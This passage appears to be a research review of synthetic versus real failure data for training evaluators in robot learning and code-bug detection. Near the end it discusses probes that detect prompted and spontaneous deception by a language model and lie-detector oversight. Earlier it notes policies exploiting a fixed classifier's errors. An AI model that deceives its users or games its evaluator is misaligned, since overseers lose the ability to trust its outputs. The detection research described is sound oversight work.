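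Training the classifier on fresh rollouts made a large difference. When a simulated arm had to push an object to a goal, the object ended 0.09 units away with VICE and 0.25 away with a classifier trained once against random behaviour. For a four-legged robot walking to a goal, the distances were 0.64 and 2.71. A policy can keep exploiting the errors of a fixed classifier, so VICE adds each new exploit to the classifier's negative examples.

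But VICE shares a flaw with generative adversarial imitation learning, because it also uses the policy's successes as negative examples. Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of success examples and rollouts, a share η of the rollouts succeed, and the successful rollouts look just like the examples. The best classifier then gives a successful outcome a score of 1/(1 + η). This score is 1 when the policy always fails, 0.83 at a 20% success rate and 0.5 when the policy always succeeds.

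A perfect classifier would still score successes above failures, but once most rollouts succeed, one trained on limited examples can tell the rollouts from the examples only by irrelevant details such as lighting. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) criticizes generative adversarial imitation learning for this. In a simulated lifting task, that method's evaluator increasingly rejected successful demonstrations it hadn't trained on.

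The objection applies less directly to VICE, whose classifier also accounts for how likely the policy was to choose each action. In theory, this prevents it from misclassifying common behaviour as bad, but it doesn't prevent overfitting. A later version, described in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), also uses labels that a person provides during training.

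### Treating rollouts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil instead treat rollouts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let L_all be the average loss from calling every rollout a failure, and L_demo the same loss on successful demonstrations. If the policy's successes resemble the demonstrations, the part of the loss that comes from real failures is

(1 − η)L_fail = L_all − ηL_demo

Suppose 40% of rollouts succeed, and the evaluator gives successes a score of 0.9 and failures 0.1. The loss is −log(0.1) = 2.30 for labelling a success as a failure and −log(0.9) = 0.105 for labelling a failure as a failure. If every rollout is labelled a failure, the average loss is 0.4 × 2.30 + 0.6 × 0.105 = 0.984. Subtracting the successes' share, 0.4 × 2.30, leaves the failures' share, 0.063. The method also stops this estimate from falling far below zero, which could otherwise happen if the network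 memorised the demonstrations.

The correction improved policies on simulated lifting and stacking, and its evaluator kept accepting new successful demonstrations. However, someone has to choose η. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best, while the evaluator rejected nearly everything at much lower values and accepted nearly everything at much higher ones. The true value of η should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed and left improving this to future work. One could estimate η by labelling a random sample of rollouts, but this would also produce labelled failures, which the evaluator could learn from directly.

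The demonstrations also have to be good. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) points out that a similar correction fails with flawed demonstrations because the policy still learns to imitate them all equally.

### Recording how an attempt failed

Labels can also describe the type of failure. In *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that an evaluator trained on a small set of success and failure labels may favour the successes it has seen and give everything else a low score. Their method sorts each task's failed videos into three clusters by visual similarity, and nobody has to name the clusters. It then learns a "failure prompt" for each cluster, a set of numbers added to the instruction, and trains the evaluator to match each failed video to its cluster's prompt.

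Adding failures helped the evaluator in new scenes and on new tasks, and failure prompts helped more than success and failure labels alone. Combining failures from random movements with near-successes worked better than using either alone. The near-successes came from partly trained policies or from noise added to successful attempts, so only some of these failures were on-policy.

*RoboFailAtlas* instead labels the failures. Its 85,969 failed attempts come from running one pretrained policy, π0.5, autonomously in two simulators. Nearly half come from the simulator where the policy succeeded only 5% of the time.

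The simulator supplies the final label. For the annotated attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash identifies the type of failure and the steps that are complete and still valid. A program then averages the completed share of each phase. For example, a task where one arm hands a block to the other has four phases, so finishing two and a half gives (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625. If the block falls, the program removes the steps that no longer hold, so the label can go down. Agreement on failure labels was 82.2% between Gemini and a human reference, and 92.5% between people.

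The extra detail didn't help the evaluator judge outcomes:

| Labels used in training | Training attempts | Success ranked above failure | Average progress error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 118,354 | 99.7% | Not applicable |
| Final outcome and progress | 23,608 | 99.5% | 0.086 |
| Outcome, progress and failure details | 23,608 | 99.5% | 0.096 |

The model with only final labels did slightly better, but it trained on five times as many attempts. On the same test, *ROBOMETER* ranked 75% of pairs correctly. It hadn't been adapted to this dataset, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the benefit came from failures rather than from familiar scenes.

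The details seem more useful for training a policy. On five simulated tasks, the starting policy succeeded 38.0% of the time. Training with the simulator's own success signal raised this to 40.8%, and training with predicted progress and success raised it to 40.0%. When the reward also subtracted penalties for predicted failures, the rate reached 50.6%, probably because some penalties arrive soon after the mistake, while the simulator's signal arrives only at the end. The result covers 100 starting scenes per task, and one task accounts for much of the gain.

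### Cost, safety and resets

Each box attempt by π∗0.6 could last ten minutes, so one round of 960 attempts could take up to 160 robot-hours. Amin and colleagues also relied on people to label outcomes, correct mistakes and reset the scene. Simulation avoids most of this work and any risk of damage, though it may miss failures that depend on real physics. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues measured part of the burden of collecting real failures.

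Human corrections can prevent expensive accidents, but they also hide failures from the evaluator. If a person catches a cup that the robot was about to drop and the attempt then succeeds, the mistake becomes part of an attempt labelled as a success. The same problem occurs when a completion corrects a subtraction error.

After a failure, an operator can finish the task from that point and record the recovery instead of resetting the scene. *RoboFailAtlas* tested this on two real-world block tasks. A policy trained on these corrections succeeded 7 percentage points more often than one trained on a similar amount of ordinary demonstrations. This is only weak evidence because each policy was tested in just 100 trials.

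Failures become harder to collect as the policy improves. A policy that succeeds half the time produces 100 failures in about 200 attempts, but one that succeeds 97% of the time needs about 3,300. Starting the policy from difficult positions, as in the collar test, yields failures faster, but the sample no longer reflects how often each kind of failure occurs in ordinary use.

Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more tasks involves another tradeoff. When *RoboFailAtlas* spread 4,739 training attempts over 50 tasks instead of 10, the average progress error across all 50 fell from 0.176 to 0.126, but the error on the original ten rose from 0.120 to 0.139.

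### How failure data ages

A recording of a dropped cup remains a valid example of lost progress whichever policy dropped it, but an estimate of eventual success can become outdated because it depends on what the policy does next. Suppose an old policy recovered from 30% of drops and the new one recovers from 90%. An evaluator trained on 300 old drops and 100 new ones would learn an average of (90 + 90)/400 = 45%, half the new policy's actual rate.

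Discarding old attempts would remove this bias but leave fewer examples. Amin and colleagues keep all of them. Each round, they also restart both the evaluator and the policy from their pretrained versions, which they found reduced drift.

In experiments on real robots, Wu and colleagues retrained the evaluator on new rollouts as the policy changed. In unfamiliar conditions, the resulting policies had success rates 15% to 20% higher than those trained with a fixed evaluator. This is good evidence for collecting failures repeatedly, though the updated evaluator also had more data, which may explain part of its advantage.

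## Synthetic and real failures compared

Researchers seldom compare synthetic and real failures on the same tasks. More often, they add several kinds of failure to an evaluator's training data at once and report that the evaluator improves. *ROBOMETER* is the clearest example of such an improvement, but its failure data is also mixed, so the result doesn't show which kind is better.

### What failures added to ROBOMETER

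Liang and colleagues trained three versions of their evaluator. The first learned only from progress labels. The second also learned to compare pairs of clips, where the worse clip was either a rewound successful video or a video from a different task. The third added failed recordings to the comparisons. The researchers tested all three on recordings from six robot setups that were not in the training data. They also ran a smaller version of the experiment in the LIBERO simulator, with 1,709 successful demonstrations and 1,929 failures for training, and tested the resulting evaluators on unfamiliar tasks from LIBERO-90. In the table, "Gap" is the average final score of successes minus that of failures.

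| Training | Value-order correlation, new scenes | Kendall's tau, new scenes | Gap, new scenes | Value-order correlation, LIBERO-90 | Kendall's tau, LIBERO-90 | Gap, LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Plus comparisons built from successes | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Plus failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

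If ties are rare, a tau of 0.31 means the evaluator put about 66% of pairs in the right order. The other two versions ordered about 77% and 82% correctly. Tau rose at both steps on each of the six setups, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to one robot or laboratory. Comparisons built entirely from successes accounted for about 70% of the total gain in new scenes.

Value-order correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 in new scenes, so it barely reflected these differences. It can still reveal an evaluator that fails on a new robot. On a small set of 27 recordings from a two-armed robot, the correlation was 0.20 for the version with only progress labels and about 0.90 for the other two.

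### Why this doesn't isolate real failures

The LIBERO failures are synthetic. Liang and colleagues made them, for both training and testing, by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to each action. The rise in tau from 0.74 to 0.92 therefore measures how well an evaluator learns to recognise the kind of failure it trained on.

The test in new scenes uses real robots, but simulators produced 73% of the mixed-quality training data, which consists of about 140,000 recordings from datasets that contain both successes and failures. FailSafe, the scripted generator, supplied about half of the total. The rest include real policy rollouts from RoboArena and from two projects in which robots collected data largely unattended. The gain from 0.54 to 0.64 could come from either the simulated or the real recordings.

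Another ablation starts with the full training recipe and removes one kind of comparison at a time:

| Comparisons removed | Kendall's tau, new scenes | Gap, new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Failed or partial attempts against better ones | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Videos of a different task | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Rewound video | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Removing rewound video hurt the evaluator's performance most, but this may be due more to how detailed the labels were than to where the failures came from. A rewound clip has a progress target for each frame, which falls as the clip plays, whereas most failed recordings were labeled only by which of two attempts was better.

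How much failed recordings help is also uncertain. Without them, tau was 0.54 in the first experiment and 0.59 in the second, and on LIBERO-90 it was 0.74 and 0.89. The second experiment may have kept some failed recordings in its other comparisons, which would make its estimate of the benefit too low.

Failure data also did little to help a weaker model. The enlarged version of ReWiND's network had a tau of 0.01 in new scenes and −0.14 on LIBERO-90. It trained on the same data as *ROBOMETER*, including the failures, and in this ablation it also learned from comparisons. The main difference was the architecture. ReWiND's network has about 500 million parameters and uses features from a frozen image encoder, while *ROBOMETER* starts from a pretrained vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The score of 0.01 is therefore evidence for using a pretrained model and doesn't count against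 rewound video.

### Training robots with ROBOMETER and RoboReward

Liang and colleagues also used *ROBOMETER* and the smaller RoboReward model to train the same robot policy, which started at 20% success on both tasks. They tested each result in 20 trials.

| Task | Success after training with ROBOMETER | Success after training with RoboReward |
|---|---|---|
| Take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table | 85% | 55% |
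| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 70% | 20% |

RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. These false acceptances harmed training by ending the attempt early and rewarding the mistake.

These results are good evidence that *ROBOMETER* is the better evaluator for training, but they don't show that failure data made it better. RoboReward was also trained on real failures from RoboArena. It gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 and was trained on about 45,000 examples, compared with *ROBOMETER*'s million. When Liang and colleagues trained *ROBOMETER* on RoboReward's data, its tau was 0.55, against 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size. Training on *ROBOMETER*'s full dataset raised it to 0.64.

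In a more direct test, Liang and colleagues used the LIBERO versions to train policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave, with five runs per evaluator. Policies learned faster with the evaluator trained on failures than with either of the other two. Those failures were demonstrations with added noise, so even crude synthetic failures can improve a policy.

### Four sources of failure for the same tasks

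Thiruvenkadam and colleagues made a comparison missing from *ROBOMETER*'s ablation. They collected failures in four ways for the same five tasks: putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups.

| Source | How they produced the failures | Recordings per task | Who assigned the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided failures | A person moved the robot's arm through a mistake, reset the objects and replayed the motion on camera | 5 | A person |
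| Policy rollouts | The policy π0 attempted the task | 20 | A person |
| Human video | A person made the mistake with their own hands | 20 | A person |
| Simulated failures | A script altered a successful demonstration | 30 | The simulator |

Only the policy rollouts show failures that the policy itself produced. Guided failures and human video show real objects and physics, but a person decided what would go wrong.

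Guided failures take the most work per recording because each requires two sessions with the robot. A policy rollout takes about half as much. Human video needs no robot, and simulated failures take almost no work once someone has built the scene. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues rank the sources by effort but don't report the minutes each takes, so readers can't calculate which gives the most improvement per hour of work.

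A separate copy of *ROBOMETER* was fine-tuned on each source of failures, alongside the same successful robot demonstrations. Every copy also trained on rewound clips and videos of the wrong task, so the experiment measures what a few extra failures add to an evaluator already trained on many others. The sources might rank differently for an evaluator trained from scratch.

### Equal amounts of data

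The offline test used 250 human-scored rollouts, half from the policy π0.5 and half from the policy MolmoAct2. With five training recordings per task, all four sources improved *ROBOMETER*, and guided failures helped most. Human video came second on ranking, ahead of the policy rollouts, even though it shows a hand instead of a robot.

This is surprising if on-policy failures are the most useful kind, but the test is poorly suited to measuring their value. The training rollouts came from π0, and the test contains none of π0's behaviour, so an evaluator might learn π0's particular mistakes very well without doing any better on this test. People also chose which mistakes to show in the guided failures and human videos, so five of those may cover a wider range of mistakes than five rollouts in which π0 repeats the same error.

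The researchers also put five examples from each source into GVL's prompt, with GPT-4o as the model, and the source made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues had more success with failures in GVL's prompt, but they scored each moment of an attempt, whereas these examples had one score for the whole attempt. The scoring may not fully explain the different results, because the studies also used different models.

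### More data sometimes hurt

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then increased the amount of data from the three cheaper sources:

- **Policy rollouts:** Ten per task worked as well as five guided failures. Twenty made the evaluator worse than the original *ROBOMETER*.
- **Human video:** Going from five to twenty recordings per task barely changed the results.
- **Simulated failures:** Performance improved up to ten per task, then declined, and fell below the original evaluator at 25 to 30.

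Doubling the number of real failures from ten to twenty also doubled the training, because the number of training steps was three times the number of recordings. The comparison therefore can't establish that twenty failures are too many. Longer training moves the evaluator further from its starting point and may erase some of what it had learned from a million recordings. Training on ten and twenty failures for the same number of steps would separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

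The labels may also contribute. A failed attempt's score becomes the target for its last frame even if the robot has lost that progress by then, so more recordings can mean more targets that are too high.

With five simulated failures per task, plain scenes without textures worked as well as realistic reconstructions. With ten, results improved for the realistic scenes but fell below the original evaluator's for the plain ones. The two kinds of scenes also ran in different simulators, so the difference may not come from appearance alone.

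### Training robots with each source

In the most direct test, π0 was trained on three of the tasks using either the original *ROBOMETER* or one of the four adapted copies. Each resulting policy had 20 trials per task, in random order, and the testers didn't know which policy they were watching.

Average success was 40% with the original evaluator and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted ones. Guided failures gave the highest average, but sources that took less effort to produce gave similar results.

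The original evaluator produced 24 successes in 60 trials, and the adapted ones produced 36 to 44. The best and worst failure sources differ by only eight successes, which could easily be chance. The worst adapted evaluator produced 12 more successes than the original, so the benefit of adding some kind of failure is better supported than any ranking of the sources. Even this comparison doesn't account for how much results would vary between training runs.

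Much of the improvement also comes from one task, cup stacking. The original evaluator gave a score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups in the scene were already stacked. Training with these scores cut the policy's success rate on the task from 45% to 5%. Without this training on cup stacking, the average success rate with the original evaluator would have been 53% instead of 40%. On lid removal, where the original evaluator already worked well, the adapted ones produced success rates of 70% to 100%, compared with 80% for the original.

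In one failed pouring attempt, the original evaluator's score climbed to 0.77 as the cup moved, although a person had given the attempt 0.4. Training with the original evaluator produced 35% success on pouring, and training with the simulated failures produced 60%.

As in the ReWiND experiments, a person marked each success, so the evaluator's false acceptances couldn't count as successes. The reward was −1 for every step until success, combined with the evaluator's progress score. Training on synthetic failures might work less well if the evaluator also decided when the task was finished.

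π0's own failures should have had an advantage here, since π0 was the policy in training, but they didn't give the highest average. One reason may be that π0's behaviour changed during training while the failure data stayed the same. Another is that the researchers used only ten rollouts per task, because that amount had scored best in the offline test.

### How well the offline test predicts training

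Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared offline scores with robot success for all 15 combinations of five evaluators and three tasks. Better ranking of rollouts correlated only weakly with higher success (r = 0.40, p = 0.139). With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.76, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. The correlation with robot success was even weaker for telling successes from failures (r = 0.24, p = 0.391).

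The offline test identified the worst evaluator, the original *ROBOMETER* on cup stacking, but was much less useful for choosing among the others. The amount of data and the training run for each source were also chosen with this test, so some of the adapted evaluators may not have been the best available for training.

Part of the problem may be that the test averages an evaluator's scores over the whole rollout. In the cup task, true progress averages 0.47 for the successful rollout with a drop and regrasp. An attempt that stops with the cup held over the box would score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which averages 0.56. A perfect progress model would therefore rank this unfinished attempt above the successful one.

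### Inserted and natural bugs in code

Software researchers have compared synthetic and real errors for longer, because a program can insert bugs automatically and public code histories record real ones. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a small model to find places where a program uses the wrong variable. The model was almost perfect on inserted bugs, but the share it found fell by 56 percentage points when they tested it on real ones.

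Real bugs are also rare. When the researchers added correct code to the test in a realistic proportion, only 3% of the model's warnings were right. The model found fewer real bugs because they differ from the inserted ones, but the many false alarms came mostly from the amount of correct code it had to check. Training on real failures would not fix the false alarms unless the training data also contained enough correct examples.

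He and colleagues then compared ways of combining about 150,000 inserted bugs of each type with a few hundred real ones. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they reported.

| Training data | Wrong variables found, of 336 | False alarms | Wrong operators found, of 491 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 119 | about 3,350 | 241 | about 2,250 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 127 | 139 |
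| Both mixed together | 81 | about 1,350 | 204 | about 1,370 |
| Inserted bugs, then more inserted bugs among mostly correct code | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Inserted bugs, then real bugs among mostly correct code | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, since they differ only in whether the final stage of training used inserted or real bugs. With real bugs, the model found more than twice as many wrong variables, with fewer false alarms, and seven times as many wrong operators. But there were too few real bugs to train a useful detector of wrong variables on them alone, and mixing them into a much larger set of inserted bugs mostly diluted their effect. A small number of real failures may therefore be most useful at the end of training.

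Training on more realistic inserted bugs also helps. *DeepMutants* (2021) found that detectors did best on the kind of inserted bug they had trained on. Replacing simple changes with ones that fit the surrounding code improved performance on real bugs by 5.82%.

These detectors were far weaker than current language models. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a larger model, CriticGPT, from the GPT-4 family, to write criticism of code. For some training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug and checked that an existing critic sometimes missed it. Other training examples used unaltered code.

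CriticGPT learned mostly from inserted bugs, but it also found more of the natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its criticisms were correct. In automated tests, critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds. The researchers suspect that less reliable labels caused the drop, because people agreed less about which criticism was better when nobody had identified a bug in advance. A synthetic failure with a reliable label can therefore be more useful than a natural one that people struggle to label.

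The natural bugs in this test were also a selected group, since a person had already noticed each of them. McAleese and colleagues found that they were typically less severe and easier for people to spot than the inserted bugs. Collections of real failures that rely on people to find them tend to leave out the subtle ones.

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested fuzzers, programs that search for bugs by feeding software many unusual inputs, and found that they discovered inserted bugs significantly sooner than natural ones. Tools that insert bugs automatically tend to place them along program paths the tools already know how to reach. Synthetic failures can be too easy or too hard, depending on who or what makes them.

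Real bugs can still be the wrong failures to train an evaluator on. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) reports that language models generally make different mistakes from human programmers, though both misread requests and miss unusual cases. An evaluator of model-written code would therefore need training on some bugs made by models, preferably including bugs from the model it will score.

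### Prompted and spontaneous lies

Researchers can also ask a language model to misbehave. If they instruct it to lie, they know which answers should be lies without checking each one. In ordinary use, however, a model that deceives its users does so without being told to.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model. In one set of scenarios, the prompt instructed the model to be honest or to deceive. In the other, the scenario only gave it a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had. Luikham then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones.

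| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100% | 89% |
| Spontaneous deception | 98% | 93% |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better than those trained on instructed deception, with balanced accuracy of 98% compared with 89%, but much of that difference arises because spontaneous deception is harder to detect. On the spontaneous cases, the probe trained on instructed deception was only 4 percentage points behind the one trained on spontaneous examples.

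Instructed examples worked much less well as training data when the probe had to identify the type of deception as well as detect it. A probe trained on them correctly labelled 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for one trained on spontaneous examples. Measuring only whether the probe detected deception would have missed most of this loss.

In a more encouraging earlier result, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on simple falsehoods could detect strategic deception in realistic scenarios such as insider trading, according to *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). Luikham's prompted and spontaneous scenarios both gave the model a fact and then asked about it, and this close resemblance may have made transfer easier. Training on prompted failures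 probably transfers best to spontaneous failures when little differs except the instruction.

A mismatch in the training data can also cause false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on simple factual statements or on a different set of dialogues, then set their thresholds to catch a fixed share of lies in the target conversations. The detectors caught that share only by also flagging an impractical number of honest answers, a problem that measuring only the share of lies caught would not reveal.

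### The sources side by side

The effects below come from different tests, so their sizes can be compared only between rows that report the same measure from the same study.

| Source | Failures covered | Label quality | Cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewound video | Progress undone through familiar scenes | Automatic for every frame, but wrong if the recording contains a slip | Almost none | Removing it cut tau in new scenes from 0.64 to 0.48 (Liang and colleagues) |
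| Changed instructions | Competent work on the wrong task | Automatic, but wrong where tasks overlap | Almost none | Removing comparisons with other tasks cut tau from 0.64 to 0.56 (Liang and colleagues) |
| Scripted mistakes in simulation | Physical mistakes on a list | Exact cause and time | Building each scene, then almost none | At least 60% average robot success, against 40% without added failures (Thiruvenkadam and colleagues) |
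| Human video | Mistakes a person chooses to act out | One score per attempt, from a person | Low, with no robot | At least 60% robot success; better ranking than policy rollouts at five per task (Thiruvenkadam and colleagues) |
| Guided robot failures | Mistakes a person chooses, with real robot motion | One score per attempt, from a person | Highest per recording | 73.3% robot success, the highest average (Thiruvenkadam and colleagues) |
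| Policy rollouts | The policy's own mistakes, in uncontrolled proportions | One score per attempt, from a person | About half the collection cost of guided failures | At least 60% robot success; ten per task helped ranking and twenty hurt (Thiruvenkadam and colleagues) |
| Corrupted reasoning steps | Errors that fit a rule | Exact where a program can check the step | Low | Raised a verifier's ProcessBench F1 score from 4.1 to 19.2 (Chi and Wang) |
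| Adversarial errors | Errors the current evaluator accepts | Depends on an automatic check that can be wrong | Heavy computing | Guided models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than with a verifier trained on fixed data (Juneja and colleagues) |
| Inserted bugs | Small edits to working code | Exact when the edit really breaks the program | Low for automatic edits, high for human ones | Found 56 percentage points fewer real bugs than inserted ones (He and colleagues) |
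| Prompted lies | Deception on request | Known from the instruction if the model obeys | Low | 89% balanced accuracy on spontaneous lies, against 93% with spontaneous training examples (Luikham) |
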